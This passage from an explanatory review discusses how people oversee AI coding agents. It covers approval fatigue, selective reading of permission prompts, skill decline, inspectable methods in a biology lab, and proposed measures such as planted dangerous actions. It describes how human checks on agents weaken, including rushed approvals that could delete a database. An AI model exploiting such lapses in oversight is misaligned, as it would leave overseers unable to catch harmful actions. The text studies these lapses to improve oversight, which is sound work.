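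The half-week figure estimates how long reading would take, based on the average amount of text per session. It doesn't measure how much staff read or needed to read. Dominguez also reports that agents spent 80% of an interactive session waiting for a person. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An agent that waits an hour while its user finishes something else may cost the company very little, and certainly less than a hasty approval that deletes a database. Anthropic's staff also use agents more heavily than most people, so other companies may have far less output to manage.

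### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues believe that current agents make people worse at overseeing them. They argue that a user has to pursue their own goal, judge each request and keep track of what the agent is doing, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it. The user copes by approving most requests quickly. The user also gets less practice at the underlying task because the agent now does it. When a serious mistake occurs, the user lacks the skill and the knowledge of the situation needed to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

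Mitchell and colleagues argue that learning to judge search results doesn't show that people will adapt to agents, because a search engine only returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. They accept that better tools and clearer logs would help, but argue that no display can make up for long sessions without a break or for a reviewer who doesn't understand the work. They want employers to provide breaks, rotate reviewers and have people regularly do the task without AI.

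Their position paper has no new measurements, and some of its evidence on declining skills comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. The survey by Salerno and colleagues supports part of the argument, since a third of respondents had become less careful. But people who stop reading routine prompts may still be able to judge a difficult one. To show that oversight damages this ability, researchers would have to test people's skills over time. This matters because many people now spend long hours with agents. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

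At the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh visited, biologists and computer scientists gave agents repeatable tasks and examined the results and logs afterwards, rather than watching the agents continuously. One task was to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "on the ground" or "in the air". A trained classifier could have used more information, such as the fly's posture, but the lead researcher saw an advantage in a simple speed cutoff. The cutoff appeared as a line on a graph, so the researcher could see whether the labels matched the movement. Choosing a method that is easy to inspect can therefore reduce how much people have to read later.

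The team also debated how much to tell the agent. Detailed instructions risked doing the scientific thinking for it, while short ones left it to make its own assumptions, whose mistakes were easier to see. In one small test, the agent did slightly worse with short instructions but used fewer tokens. Most users couldn't take this much care, because they just want a task finished, whereas the laboratory team's purpose was to evaluate agents. Samir Passi also co-wrote the interview study with Dhanorkar and the position paper with Mitchell, so the three works don't independently support one another.

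### The case for selective reading

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe developers' shortcuts as "necessary adaptations" to systems that produce too much for anyone to review in full, not as laziness. Applying the reporter's threshold from the formal models to the reader shows when skipping is sensible. Suppose careful reading takes 30 seconds and a bad command would take eight hours (28,800 seconds) to repair. Even if careful reading always caught the problem, it would save time only when the chance of damage was above 30/28,800, or 1 in 960. The risk from a command that lists files is far below that threshold, while the risk from one that deletes files outside the project could be far above it.

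Much of the evidence fits the view that overseers read selectively. Most of the surveyed practitioners look more closely at requests to write or delete, and users reject many plans while approving nearly all routine commands. But selective reading works only if people can recognise what deserves attention. The paid testers mostly could not, and we don't yet know whether people with their own projects to protect do better.

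Mitchell and colleagues suggest several measurements that could help settle the question, including review times, refusals, requests for more information and responses to planted errors. Regularly testing reviewers' skills without AI would also be useful, because it could distinguish those who don't look at the work from those who can no longer judge it.

| Measurement over several months | If people read selectively | If overseeing agents wears them down |
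|---|---|---|
| Planted dangerous actions refused | High and steady, even if overall approval rises | Falling |
| Time spent on each request | Longer for riskier or more complicated actions | Short for all of them |
| Requests for more information | More common when the stakes are high | Declining even when the stakes are high |
| Errors found in similar work without AI | Steady | Falling |

A falling refusal rate would not be enough to show that overseers are growing numb to requests, because agents improve and users learn which requests are harmless. Mitchell and colleagues cite Ancker and colleagues' study of clinical reminders as a model for tracking refusals, but it found little sign that doctors simply grew numb to alerts over time. Researchers would need to follow the same people and randomly vary how many requests they receive, because otherwise those who receive the most may also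 differ in their work or experience.

Companies that sell agents could already compare how long users spend on risky and routine approval prompts. Anthropic's published figures don't include this comparison. Employers could collect the same data, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that doing so would amount to surveillance and that managers might use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who knew that short review times counted against them could leave a prompt open for a minute and then approve it unread.
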